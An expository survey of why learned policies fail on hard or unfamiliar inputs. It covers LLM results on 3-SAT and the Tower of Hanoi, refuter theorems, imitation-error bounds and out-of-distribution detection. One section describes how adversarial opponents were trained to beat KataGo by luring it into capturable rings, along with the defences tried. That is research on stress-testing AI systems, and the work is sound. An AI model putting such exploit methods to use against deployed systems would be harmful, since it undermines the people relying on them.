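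Results on single problems don't follow complexity either. Gemma 3 27B, a fairly small model, solved 78.7% of the 3-SAT statements, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 76.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash only 30.1%. All three were given the same NP-complete problem, so the differences must come from how they read the statements and wrote the programs.

### 3-SAT in writing

Models do worse on SAT when they have to work through a formula in text. Zhang, Chen and Chen (2026), in *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, gave twelve models random 3-SAT formulas with 75 variables, at ratios from 3.5 to 5.5 clauses per variable. Most models called nearly all the formulas satisfiable, even at high ratios, where almost none are. A model that does this scores close to 100% at a ratio of 3.5 and close to zero at 5, without reasoning about the formula. Only GPT-5's share of "satisfiable" answers fell roughly as a solver's does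 when the ratio rises, and even then it fell too late and too gradually.

Zhang and colleagues then built pairs of formulas to make guessing less effective. They took unsatisfiable formulas with a ratio between 3.5 and 4, where most random formulas are satisfiable, and made each one satisfiable with a single edit, such as removing one "not". A model got credit only if it classified both formulas in a pair correctly. Always answering "satisfiable" gets half the formulas right but no pairs, and tossing a coin gets 25% of pairs right on average.

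GPT-5 classified 79% of the pairs correctly at 25 variables and 35% at 50. Only about 20% of its runs at 50 variables finished before a timeout, so the 35% must cover only finished runs, and GPT-5 must have classified a smaller share of all pairs correctly. Models without special reasoning training mostly scored below 20% with 25 or more variables.

These failures show how little search fits into written text, not that every fast method would fail on these formulas. A modern solver decides a random formula with fifty variables in a fraction of a second. Even a formula with 25 variables has about 34 million assignments, which a program can try in under a second but a model can't write out. The model has to rule out large groups of assignments at once, as a solver does, and keep track of what it has ruled out.

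As a control, Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with 2-SAT, where every clause has two parts and a fast algorithm exists. GPT-5 still did well at 50 variables. This suggests that its trouble with 3-SAT comes partly from the need for search, not just from the notation. But the 2-SAT formulas may also have been shorter, since random 2-SAT formulas become unsatisfiable at about one clause per variable, a much lower ratio than for 3-SAT.

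The researchers also translated the 3-SAT formulas into problems about networks and about packing objects. Most models gave the same answer to the translated problem as to the original formula in more than 80% of cases. The researchers take this as a sign of stable decision rules. But a model that always answers "yes" would also give matching answers every time, so high agreement alone doesn't show that the wording was unimportant.

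Models failed at much smaller sizes in an earlier experiment. In *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?*, Hazra, Venturato and colleagues (2025) tested models on about 5,000 formulas with at most ten variables, at ratios from 1 to 11. A model had to find a satisfying assignment or report that none existed. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3 did well at low and high ratios, but their accuracy fell to about 10% near the peak of difficulty. Intractability can't explain this drop, because a formula with ten variables has only 1,024 possible assignments.

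DeepSeek R1, which DeepSeek built from V3 with reinforcement learning, did far better. Its accuracy near the peak was higher than the other models' accuracy on the easy formulas, and it was nearly perfect on 2-SAT. R1 wrote much longer answers, and longer still in the hard region. They contained a recognisable search, in which the model picked a variable, followed the consequences, and went back when it reached a contradiction.

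Most of R1's mistakes were lapses in carrying out this search. It sometimes considered only 47 of 48 clauses, treated a variable as still set after undoing the choice, or stopped before exploring every branch. Its search was also less orderly when Hazra and colleagues presented the formula as a restaurant order that had to satisfy people with different tastes.

Newer models have scored above 10%. GPT-5 scored 79% at 25 variables, on a stricter test with more than twice as many variables as the one that produced the 10% figure. Accuracy still fell as the formulas grew, but the decline began at a larger size.

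### Are models weakest where solvers are slowest?

The dip near 4.27 clauses per variable could occur because a model's errors track the difficulty of search, or because the model looks only at this ratio, a shortcut that fails there. Verma (2026), in *Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard*, separated the two explanations by building formulas with nearly the same ratio but very different difficulty for a solver.

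Each formula describes a network. Every link is a variable, and every node requires the number of true links that meet there to be odd, or to be even. If an odd number of nodes require an odd count, no assignment works, because each true link is counted at two nodes and the counts must therefore add up to an even number. There is a short proof of this for a ladder-shaped network, but for a random, well-connected network the usual kind of proof takes exponentially many steps. Verma also included dense random formulas that are unsatisfiable and easy for solvers, and measured difficulty by how often the solver Glucose ran into a contradiction. The table compares this measure with the accuracy of three language models, in per cent.

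| Unsatisfiable formulas | Solver contradictions at about 60 variables (median) | Llama 3.3 | Llama 4 | Mistral Large 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-connected network | 5,550 | 18 | 53 | 30 |
| Ladder | 117 | 38 | 22 | 47 |
| Random, 6 clauses per variable | 44 | 27 | 0 | 2 |

Llama 4's accuracy falls from the top row to the bottom, the opposite of what we would expect if models failed where solvers struggle. Two of the three models did better on ladders than on well-connected networks, but the average difference across all three was under two points. The random formulas, the easiest for the solver, gave some of the worst results. Llama 4 called all of them satisfiable, including the unsatisfiable ones, so its perfect score on the satisfiable ones is little evidence of skill.

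Verma next tested whether the layout of a formula mattered. A pigeonhole formula states that each pigeon can have its own hole even though there is one fewer hole than pigeons. Llama 3.3 correctly rejected all five formulas of this kind in their standard layout. Verma then renamed the variables and shuffled the clauses, which left the logic unchanged, and the model was right on only 7% of these versions. Verma concludes that this model's answers depended on the surface form, but does not claim the same for models in general.

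These results apply to models that gave a verdict without a long search. In a further experiment, Verma found that a reasoning model did not consistently write more tokens on the formulas that were harder for the solver. No one has yet tested whether the formulas that are harder for the solver are also harder for the strongest current models. They should be harder for a model that faithfully carries out a solver's search, at least until it runs out of space.

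### Long calculations on easy problems

Accuracy also falls with instance size on problems that have fast algorithms. Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026), in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, tested two strong models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, on a task that does not require exponential search. A hidden formula is a list of terms, each of which is either on or off in a given example. A term that is on counts as true if three particular bits out of twelve are all 1. The output is 1 if an odd number of terms are true. The model is given the first *g* terms and 32 examples, and must find the three bits of the next term.

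The method is to work out how many of the known terms are true for each example and remove their effect from the output. What remains is 1 exactly when the three unknown bits are all 1. There are only 220 ways to choose three bits out of twelve, so a program can check them all. The table shows the number of correct answers among completed attempts.

| Known terms | Sol, no code | Opus, no code | Sol, with code | Opus, with code |
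|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 44 of 46 | 49 of 50 |

Small errors that build up could explain the collapse. With 127 known terms and 32 examples, the direct method takes 32 × 127 = 4,064 checks. If the model makes a mistake in one check out of a thousand, and any mistake spoils the answer, it succeeds 62% of the time with 15 known terms, 2% with 127 and 0.03% with 255, which is close to what Opus did. The true error rate may differ, because a careful solver could survive a few mistakes.

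A control experiment with two smaller Qwen3 models supports this account. After a model had written a program that solved the step with 31 known terms, Koplow and colleagues left the program in view but stopped the model from running code. On the next step, the models had to carry out the method by hand, and their accuracy was at most 0.4%.

Models show a similar decline when they follow links through a graph. *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (2025) tested five models, including o3, on finding connections in branching graphs. Accuracy dropped abruptly and reached zero as the models had to look further ahead, and it dropped sooner when there were more branches. R1 and o3-mini could look further ahead before their accuracy fell than models without reasoning training could. Accuracy also fell quickly on long single chains, where the models had no branches to choose between. The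 paper attributes this to limited reasoning ability, since the models had not run out of tokens. Intractability cannot be the cause, because a simple program can follow a chain of any length.

The decline persists in models from 2026. In *GraphNIAH* (2026), a test on real-world graphs, the accuracy of GPT-5.6 Sol and three Gemini models fell from 69–88% to 43–67% as the connected part of the graph grew from 100 to 250 nodes. The accuracy of GPT-5.6 Luna and the Qwen3.5 models fell from about 65% to 39–48% as question depth rose from 4 to 8, then seemed to level off. This levelling-off may not reflect any remaining skill, because from depth 16 most models gave the same answer, usually "no", to nearly every question about whether one node could be reached from another.

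Training data can produce such limits even for short answers. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) reports an experiment on models trained from scratch, so the researchers knew exactly what the training data contained. The models' written reasoning worked on familiar data but broke down when the researchers changed the kind of task, the length or the format. Commercial models are trained on far more varied text, so the experiment doesn't show how soon they will fail, but it does show that writing out steps isn't enough by itself to make a model reliable outside its training distribution.

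### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, researchers at Apple published the best-known experiment of this kind, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025). They tested reasoning models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini on four puzzles. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The other puzzles involved swapping checkers, rearranging stacks of blocks and taking people across a river. They made each puzzle larger step by step and collected 25 answers per model at each size.

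On small puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better on medium-sized ones, and on large ones the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero. Near that point, the reasoning models also began to write less, although most were well below their token limits. Shojaee and colleagues interpreted this as a basic limit on how reasoning models scale.

The Tower of Hanoi is not NP-hard, so a model's failure to solve it is not evidence of intractability. A short, well-known procedure gives every move without any search, but the solution takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves for *n* disks. The table assumes that a move takes ten tokens to write and that the model gets each move right 99.5% of the time.

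| Disks | Moves | Tokens | Chance of no mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 86% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 28% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 0.6% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | About one in a billion |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | Practically zero |

A reply, *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), argued that the experiment had measured how much text the models could output instead of how well they could reason. Claude Opus did most of the writing, according to one of the reply's two authors. The reply argued that the models partly recognized their own output limits, that some of the puzzles had no solution, and that the length of a solution is a poor measure of a problem's difficulty.

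The objection about length is right for the largest puzzles. At ten tokens per move, the solution for 13 disks exceeds the limit of 64,000 tokens. But the models began to fail at about eight disks, where the list of moves takes up only a small part of the limit. The drop in how much the models wrote is harder to interpret, because a model might stop early either because it predicts that it will run out of space or because it has lost track of the solution.

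The objection about unsolvable puzzles applies to the river crossing, in which pairs of people have to cross under rules about who may be left together. For the larger puzzles, Shojaee and colleagues used a boat that holds three people. No more than five pairs can cross with that boat, so we can't learn anything about a model from its failures with six or more. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet also failed with three pairs and a boat for two, which can be solved in 11 moves, even though it was nearly perfect on the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31.

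Shojaee and colleagues suggest that large river-crossing puzzles are rare on the web and so seldom appeared in the models' training data. They add that a problem's computational complexity alone does not determine how difficult it will be for a language model. Their evidence supports this conclusion better than the stronger claim that the models have a basic limit on reasoning.

Two of their other findings are hard to attribute to flaws in the test. Giving the models the full procedure for the Tower of Hanoi did not help, much as a working program did not help the Qwen3 models once they could no longer run it. Claude also made its first mistake before move 50 with twelve disks, but only after move 100 with ten. If mistakes were equally likely at every move, the number of disks would not affect when the first one came.

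Later experiments tried to remove the output limit. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) notes that the models had particular trouble when they had to give the whole solution in one pass. Su, Marques and colleagues (2025), in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, instead let a model make one move at a time and see the new position after each. Performance still collapsed, at puzzle sizes no larger than before. As the puzzles grew, the model's choices diverged further from both the best moves and random ones, which suggests that it was following a fixed and often wrong pattern.

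The interface in that experiment carried out moves but did not help choose them. A few lines of code can do both, printing the correct moves for any number of disks. Training can also teach a model to use simpler tools on larger problems. In *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025), models with a fixed amount of memory learned to use a search command to look up earlier parts of their input. After training to evaluate small graphs of variables, they could solve graphs with 1,000 nodes. Those models had practised a complete procedure with the tool, whereas the model in Su and colleagues' experiment had to work out each move for itself.

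## Can inputs on which a trained policy fails be found on purpose?

The experiments in the previous section found failures by making problems larger or less familiar. Someone with a copy of a policy can also search for its errors directly. For SAT, they could compare it with a slow but reliable solver on every input of length *n*, as in the proof about the universal distribution, but this takes exponential time. Gutfreund, Shaltiel and Ta-Shma (2007), in *If NP Languages Are Hard on the Worst-Case, Then It Is Easy*, proved that a polynomial-time procedure can find errors. Given the code of any polynomial-time program for SAT that is not always right, the procedure produces at most three formulas, at least one of which the program gets wrong.

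### Three formulas, at least one error

The procedure first uses the program, *B*, to build a second program, *S*, that searches for a satisfying assignment one variable at a time, like the circuit in Karp and Lipton's proof. *S* stops if *B* classifies the original formula as unsatisfiable. Otherwise, it runs *B* on the two formulas produced by setting the next variable to true and to false, and continues with one that *B* classifies as satisfiable. This search exposes an error if *B* classifies a formula as satisfiable but both formulas produced from it as unsatisfiable, because at least one of the three answers must be wrong. It also exposes an error if *S* sets every variable and the assignment fails, because *B* has then classified a false formula as satisfiable.

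The procedure then writes down the statement "there is a satisfiable formula of length *n* for which *S* finds no satisfying assignment". A proof of this statement consists of a formula *x* and an assignment that satisfies it, and anyone can check the proof by testing the assignment and running *S* on *x*. The statement is therefore an NP question, and Cook and Levin's translation turns it into a SAT formula, Φ. The more direct statement "*B* errs on some formula of length *n*" would not work, because *B* might err only by calling unsatisfiable formulas satisfiable, and nobody knows short proofs of such errors.

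Finally, the procedure runs *S* on Φ. If *S* fails at length *n*, then Φ is satisfiable and every possible result leads to an error.

| Result of running *S* on Φ | Where *B* errs |
|---|---|
| *B* calls Φ unsatisfiable | On Φ |
| *S* exposes an error on the way | On one of at most three formulas |
| *S* finds a satisfying assignment for Φ | On *x*, or on one of at most three formulas that *S* reaches from *x* |

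In the last row, the assignment encodes a satisfiable formula *x* that *S* cannot solve. Running *S* on *x* must therefore end with *B* returning "unsatisfiable" or with one of the two kinds of exposed error.

For example, if *B* always outputs "unsatisfiable", *S* stops at once, and Φ is the formula *B* gets wrong. If *B* always outputs "satisfiable", *S* sets all the variables without guidance, and *B* is wrong about the false formula that remains when the assignment fails.

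If P ≠ NP, *S* cannot solve SAT, so it fails at infinitely many lengths. The procedure also works on a policy that accepts or declines the bets described earlier. The right choice on each bet depends on whether a formula is satisfiable, so the policy is in effect a program for SAT. The procedure yields at most three bets, and the policy chooses wrongly on at least one of them.

### The cost of finding an error

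The procedure needs *B*'s code, because Φ describes *B*'s whole computation. It also takes much longer to run than *B*. If *B* takes nᵃ steps, the procedure takes n^(da²), where *d* is a constant that doesn't depend on *B*. Even if *d* were only 1, with *a* = 3 and *n* = 100 the procedure would take 10¹⁸ steps, or about 32 years at a billion steps per second, while *B* would take a million steps, or a millisecond.

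The theorem does not provide a practical test for a language model either. The proof relies on *B*'s answer to Φ, which encodes many runs of the policy and is therefore longer than the computation it describes. Φ would not fit in the input of a network that accepts at most 256,000 tokens.

### How often the policy errs

A program that runs the procedure and outputs one of the three formulas at random is a samplable source of hard inputs for *B*. If *B* is randomised, it errs on one of the three formulas with probability at least about one half, and the program outputs that formula a third of the time. Vereshchagin (2013), in *Improving on Gutfreund, Shaltiel, and Ta-Shma's Paper*, calculates that the original proof gives an error rate of 1/6 − ε, for any ε > 0, at infinitely many input lengths.

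Vereshchagin raises this rate to 1/3 − ε by running *B* many times on each formula. If *B* gives its more common answer less than two thirds of the time on some formula, the source always outputs that formula, and *B* errs on it more than a third of the time whatever the right answer is. Otherwise the source picks each formula with a probability proportional to 1/(2u − 1), where *u* is the frequency of *B*'s more common answer. For example, if the frequencies are 1, 1 and 0.75, the source picks the formulas with probabilities 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, and *B*'s error rate is at least 0.375 whichever formula it usually gets wrong.

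No source can guarantee a failure rate above one half, because a program that tosses a coin is right half the time on every formula. Whether some source can always get close to one half was still open in 2013. For deterministic programs, Gutfreund and colleagues show that some fast procedure is certain, again at infinitely many lengths, to output a formula on which the program fails.

### Repairing the policy

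The hard source is specific to one policy. Developers can store the correct answers to the three formulas, but the repaired policy is a new program, and the procedure can find errors in it too. If P ≠ NP, this remains true however many times they repair the policy.

Gutfreund and colleagues describe the consequence by adding a sixth world to Impagliazzo's five. In Heuristica, every samplable source of inputs has some fast algorithm that does well on it. In "Super-Heuristica", a single fast algorithm would do well on all of them, so its users would not have to worry about distribution shift. The theorem shows this world cannot exist. Ruling out Heuristica as well would require one polynomial-time source that defeats every policy, and the theorem does not produce one.

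The formulas the procedure finds are also very unusual, since they describe the policy's own computation or come from solving such a description. People who use SAT programs to check chip designs are unlikely to encounter them. The theorem limits the promises developers can make that cover every source of inputs, but it implies little about the error rate on any source they actually use.

### Refuters

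Chen and colleagues study such procedures, called *refuters*, for many problems. A refuter for a program is a fast procedure that, for infinitely many *n*, takes *n* and prints an input of length *n* on which the program errs. They prove that if P ≠ PSPACE, every polynomial-time program for a standard PSPACE-complete problem has a polynomial-time refuter. Planning with a hidden state is PSPACE-hard, so the refuter's output can be translated into a planning problem that a given fast planner gets wrong. Chen and colleagues find this counterintuitive because there is probably no quick way to confirm that the planner's answer is wrong.

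These refuters, like the three-formula procedure, work on programs that handle inputs of every length. Developers might instead train a separate network for each length, with weights that no fast program could have found. For this case, Atserias proved that if SAT has no polynomial-size circuits, a fast randomised program can find errors in any such family of circuits.

Some hard problems have no refuter. One is recognising strings that no short program can print within a generous time limit. Nearly all strings are of this kind, so a program that always outputs "no" is almost always wrong. But a fast deterministic procedure can never print one of its errors, because the procedure and the string's length *n* would together form a short program for that string. Choosing a string at random easily finds an error. Chen and colleagues also show that, under plausible conjectures, some NP problems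 outside P have no refuters.

### Inputs that defeat every small network

A refuter must be given a specific policy to find errors in, but a single list of inputs can cause errors in every circuit of a given size. Lipton and Young prove this in *Simple Strategies for Large Zero-Sum Games with Applications to Complexity Theory* and call such a list an *anti-checker*. Let *C* be the size in bits of the smallest circuit that is right on every input of length *n*. For large enough *n* and any size *s* up to *C*/(27*n*), there is a list of 9*s* inputs such that every circuit of size *s* is wrong on at least a sixth of them.

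Suppose inputs have 1,000 bits and the smallest correct circuit takes 2.7 × 10¹³ bits to write down. The theorem then gives a list of nine billion inputs, about 1.1 terabytes in total. Every circuit that can be written down in a billion bits gets at least a sixth of the list wrong, however its developers trained it.

The proof treats the problem as a game in which one player picks a circuit of size *s* and the other picks an input, scoring if the circuit errs. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, there must be a distribution over inputs on which every such circuit errs often, or a random mixture of circuits that is right on each input with probability clearly above one half, or both. If the mixture existed, a majority vote among circuits drawn from it, their number only proportional to *n*, would be right on every input. Together they would form a correct circuit smaller than *C*, which is impossible.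 The hard distribution must therefore exist, and a modest sample from it is enough to make the list.

A list of inputs that exposes errors in every circuit up to a given size is much harder to find than a single policy's errors. Lipton and Young place the task at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, since the same list must work against all of those circuits. A somewhat larger circuit can also handle every input on the list correctly by storing the answers.

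### Trained opponents in Go

In practice, people find failures by training another network to look for them. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained opponents against a frozen copy of KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned by playing against itself, and it chooses moves with a neural network and a tree search. Each opponent learned only from its own moves, and its tree search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers could run KataGo's network on any position, but the attack did not use the network's weights directly.

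The researchers' first opponent won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the opponent was ahead on points. After training with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo, it won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. The researchers added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing prematurely, and the opponent lost all of its next 1,000 games.

They repeated the attack on this protected version and got an opponent with a different strategy. Training this opponent took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. It lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. The table shows its results against KataGo without the passing rule. When it searches 4,096 positions per move, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players.

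| Positions KataGo searches per move | Games | Opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

KataGo lost most of these games even when it searched ten million positions per move, which takes more than an hour on good consumer hardware. Its estimated chance of winning typically stayed above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until one move before.

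The opponent plays Go badly enough that amateurs beat it. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the opponent's strategy from its games and used it to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. People had used KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited this weakness before, so years of ordinary use were a poor guide to KataGo's worst case.

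The researchers point out that KataGo was bound to have weaknesses, because perfect play in Go is intractable. But intractability doesn't explain this one, since amateurs can easily learn to handle the ring positions, and so a fast policy could get them right. The weakness more likely comes from the training distribution, because a program that plays only against copies of itself may rarely encounter such positions.

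### Defences in Go

KataGo's developer responded by starting 0.08% of its training games from ring positions. The original opponent then lost all 50 games against a version that searched 32 positions per move. After further training against the new versions, the opponent won 47% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move and 17.5% when it searched 100,000.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence, along with two other defences. For one, they alternated nine times between training an opponent and training KataGo to beat it. For the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board through small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer. They then trained new opponents against each defended program.

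| Defended program | Positions searched per move | New opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on ring positions, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| Trained on ring positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Trained on ring positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

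The opponent in the top row found a new trick. It gets KataGo to give away two stones for nothing, and a rule against repeating positions then stops KataGo from recapturing. The other opponents all used versions of the ring. To a human player, these versions differ only slightly and are equally easy to defend against, but training KataGo on one gave it little protection against the next.

The defences did increase the computation needed for an attack. The opponent with an 81% win rate at 512 positions won only 4% of games at 4,096, and the one with a 42% win rate at 65,536 positions needed about a quarter of the computation that had gone into the defended program. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any one fixed opponent takes little computation, so training on a large enough collection of attacks might work. In their nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much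 computation as learning to resist them.

Methods that find failures with less computation would therefore help developers as well as attackers. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes one such method, MADRID, which searches for varied situations where a game-playing policy does badly. It works with any kind of policy and doesn't train an opponent.

### Mistakes that lead to unfamiliar inputs

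Even without an opponent, a policy can reach inputs on which it fails, because its own actions affect what it sees next. Suppose a driving policy learns by copying a careful driver. The driver never leaves the road, so the training data contain no examples of how to get back onto it. After one small steering mistake, the policy may be in a situation it has never seen, and it may go on making mistakes for the rest of the journey.

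Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how much this can cost. Suppose a task has *T* steps, and each step can lose at most 1 unit of reward. In the situations that the expert encounters, the policy differs from the expert with probability *e* per step, on average. Until the policy's first mistake, it sees exactly what the expert would have seen, so the probability that it makes any mistake is at most *eT*. In the worst case a mistake ruins the whole task and costs *T*. The expected loss is therefore at most

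eT × T = eT².

With *e* = 0.0001 and *T* = 100, the policy matches the expert 99.99% of the time, and the bound is 1 unit. If mistakes did not affect later inputs, the bound would be *eT*, or 0.01 units. If mistakes are equally likely at every step, the worst case is about 0.5 units, because on average half the task remains after a mistake, and all of it can go wrong.

One remedy is to let the policy act during training and have the expert label the situations it reaches. For DAgger, one such method, the bound is roughly μeT, where μ is the most loss that a single wrong action can add if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If each mistake adds at most 1 unit, the loss in the example falls to about 0.01. But if one wrong action can irreparably ruin the task, μ can be as large as T, and the bound is eT² again.

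### When errors do not compound quadratically

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, argue that copying an expert from recordings is often less risky than the bound suggests. If *p* is the probability that the policy departs from the expert at least once during a run, the expected loss is at most *pT*. The older analysis allows *p* to grow in proportion to *T*, but Foster and colleagues prove that under certain conditions *p* depends on the number of recorded runs and not on their length.

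The table compares the bounds for a policy with *e* = 0.0001 and *p* = 0.01.

| Steps | Mistakes don't affect later inputs | eT² | pT, if *p* doesn't grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 1 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 100 | 10 |

The new result doesn't improve the bound for the 100-step example, but its bound grows more slowly as the task gets longer. Foster and colleagues tested this on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, with rewards scaled so that the total didn't depend on task length. The loss stayed the same or fell slightly as the tasks got longer. In simplified experiments with language generation, length also made little difference, though those results were less clear.

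The proof holds only if the expert always chooses the same action in the same situation, the policy uses the same weights at every step, and training uses the logarithmic loss, which penalises the policy for giving the expert's action a low probability. These conditions are common in practice. If the policy has separate weights for each step, or if the expert sometimes chooses at random, the number of recorded runs needed can still grow with T² in the worst case.

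The result also assumes that some setting of the weights reproduces the expert exactly. If the expert follows an NP-hard ideal rule and the premises of the earlier argument hold, no polynomial-size network can do this on every input. Foster and colleagues extend their guarantees to policies that can't match the expert, but leave a thorough study of such policies to later work. Unless the task's inputs have enough structure to allow an exact copy, some mistakes will remain no matter how many runs the developers record. How harmful these mistakes are will depend on whether the policy can recover from the situations they lead to.

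## How can a system tell that an input lies outside what its policy was trained for?

A driving policy that has steered off the road could hand over to a slower planner if something detects the problem in time. Such a fallback needs a quick test to decide whether to trust the learned policy on a given input or start an explicit search. The test can examine the input, the policy's answer, or signs of uncertainty in the policy.

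The earlier limits on programs that sometimes output "don't know" apply here too. If P ≠ NP, a fast trigger that catches every error on an NP-hard problem must start more than polynomially many searches at some input lengths.

### False alarms and misses

Suppose that 1% of inputs are unfamiliar, and that the policy is wrong on all of these and right on all the others. A trigger detects 90% of the unfamiliar inputs and gives a false alarm on 5% of the familiar ones. Out of 10,000 inputs, it flags 90 of the 100 unfamiliar ones and 495 of the 9,900 familiar ones.

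| | Sent to search | Answered by the policy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Familiar | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| All inputs | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

So 5.85% of inputs trigger a search, though only about 15% of those need one, and another 0.1% of inputs are unfamiliar but go undetected. If the search always succeeds, the trigger cuts the error rate from 1% to 0.1%. But if a search takes a thousand times as long as the policy, the average time per input rises about sixtyfold, mostly because of false alarms. A less sensitive trigger, with 70% detection and 1% false alarms, would start a search for only 1.69% of inputs, but the undetected unfamiliar inputs would rise from 0.1% to 0.3% of all inputs.

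The figures also change with the share of unfamiliar inputs. If a distribution shift raises that share to 20%, the original trigger sends 22% of inputs to search, and 82% of those are unfamiliar. The trigger's error rates stay the same, but the unfamiliar inputs it misses now make up 2% of all inputs, twenty times the earlier share.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

The usual approach is to learn what training inputs look like and flag anything different, but the training data contains no examples of the inputs to be flagged. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), which extends their 2022 paper, Fang, Li and colleagues prove that no method can detect such inputs well for every pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions.

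One obstacle is that familiar and unfamiliar inputs can overlap. Suppose familiar temperature readings are spread evenly between 0 and 20 degrees, and unfamiliar ones between 10 and 30. If 10% of readings are unfamiliar, trusting every reading between 10 and 20 degrees gives an error rate of 5%, and distrusting them all gives 45%. If 90% are unfamiliar, the two figures swap. The training data are the same in both cases, so whichever rule the learner picks, it will do 40 points worse than the best rule in one of them.

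Detection can fail even when the familiar and unfamiliar distributions don't overlap. Fang and colleagues proved this for classifiers of limited capacity, and Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, extended it to classifiers of any kind. A finite sample always leaves gaps, and a new input in a gap may come from a part of the familiar distribution that the sample missed or from an unfamiliar source.

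A system can detect unfamiliar inputs if every one of them is more than some known distance τ from every familiar input. It can then accept any input within τ of a training example and flag the rest. With this rule, the system never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it raises fewer false alarms as training examples fill the familiar region. Garov and Chaudhuri show that a known limit on the region's width gives a known limit on the number of examples needed. That number can still be huge. If the familiar inputs fill a ten-dimensional cube with sides 10τ long, covering it takes nearly four billion examples at minimum.

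Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere, although their theory supports detection when unfamiliar images clearly differ from familiar ones in content and style. Logical formulas lack this clear separation, since deleting one "not" can make an unsatisfiable formula satisfiable. The policy may therefore fail on an input that is almost identical to one from training.

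An input's familiarity also doesn't determine its difficulty, since a familiar input can be too hard for the policy and an unfamiliar one can be easy. A trigger could test for difficulty instead, but even recognising that a planning problem is easy can be NP-hard.

### Abstaining with a sample of the new inputs

Developers can often collect a sample of the inputs that a policy receives in use, even if they don't know the right answers. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) shows that such a sample makes strong guarantees possible if the policy is also allowed to refuse to answer.

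Both conditions are necessary. A policy that must always answer can be wrong on every input unlike those in training. Without a sample, an adversary who finds a single error can repeat it indefinitely, because each copy looks normal and only the large number of copies is suspicious.

As before, let P be the training distribution and Q the distribution in use. The guarantee is that, with high probability,

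P(refuse) + Q(answer and err) ≤ ε.

It limits refusals only on training inputs, because a policy that receives nothing but unfamiliar inputs may have to refuse them all.

Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows.

1. Train a classifier *h* on the labelled examples.
2. Look for another classifier of the same type that agrees with *h* on the training inputs but disagrees with it on many of the new ones.
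3. Refuse all inputs on which the two disagree, and repeat until no such classifier remains.

The proof assumes that the correct rule is a classifier of this type. The correct rule agrees with *h* on the training inputs. So if *h* were wrong on many of the new inputs it still answered, the correct rule would be the kind of classifier that step 2 looks for, and the algorithm would not have stopped.

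With *n* examples and a class of classifiers of complexity *d*, the error bound is about √(d/n), compared with d/n when the distribution doesn't change. For *d* = 100 and a million examples, that is 1% instead of 0.01%, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Goldwasser and colleagues ran a small experiment with handwritten letters. A variant of the algorithm trained only on lower-case letters had high accuracy on a mixture of lower-case and capital letters, and most of the letters it refused to classify were capitals.

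The proof assumes that the class contains the correct rule, but no class of polynomial-size networks contains an NP-hard ideal rule. Goldwasser and colleagues show that if the best classifier in the class has an error rate of η on both distributions, no algorithm can guarantee a total of errors and refusals below a constant multiple of √η. If η is 1%, √η is 10%. Step 2 is also NP-hard for some very simple classes, so deciding when to use a slow search may itself require a slow search.

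Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, avoid that step by letting the learner reject the whole collection of new inputs. If the learner accepts them, its error rate on them must be low, and it must almost always accept inputs drawn from the training distribution. One of their methods computes the mean of every product of up to *k* features over the new inputs, and rejects them if any mean differs noticeably from its value under the training distribution. This is fast for small *k*, and it works for decision trees and several other simple classes when the training inputs are, for example, uniformly random bits.

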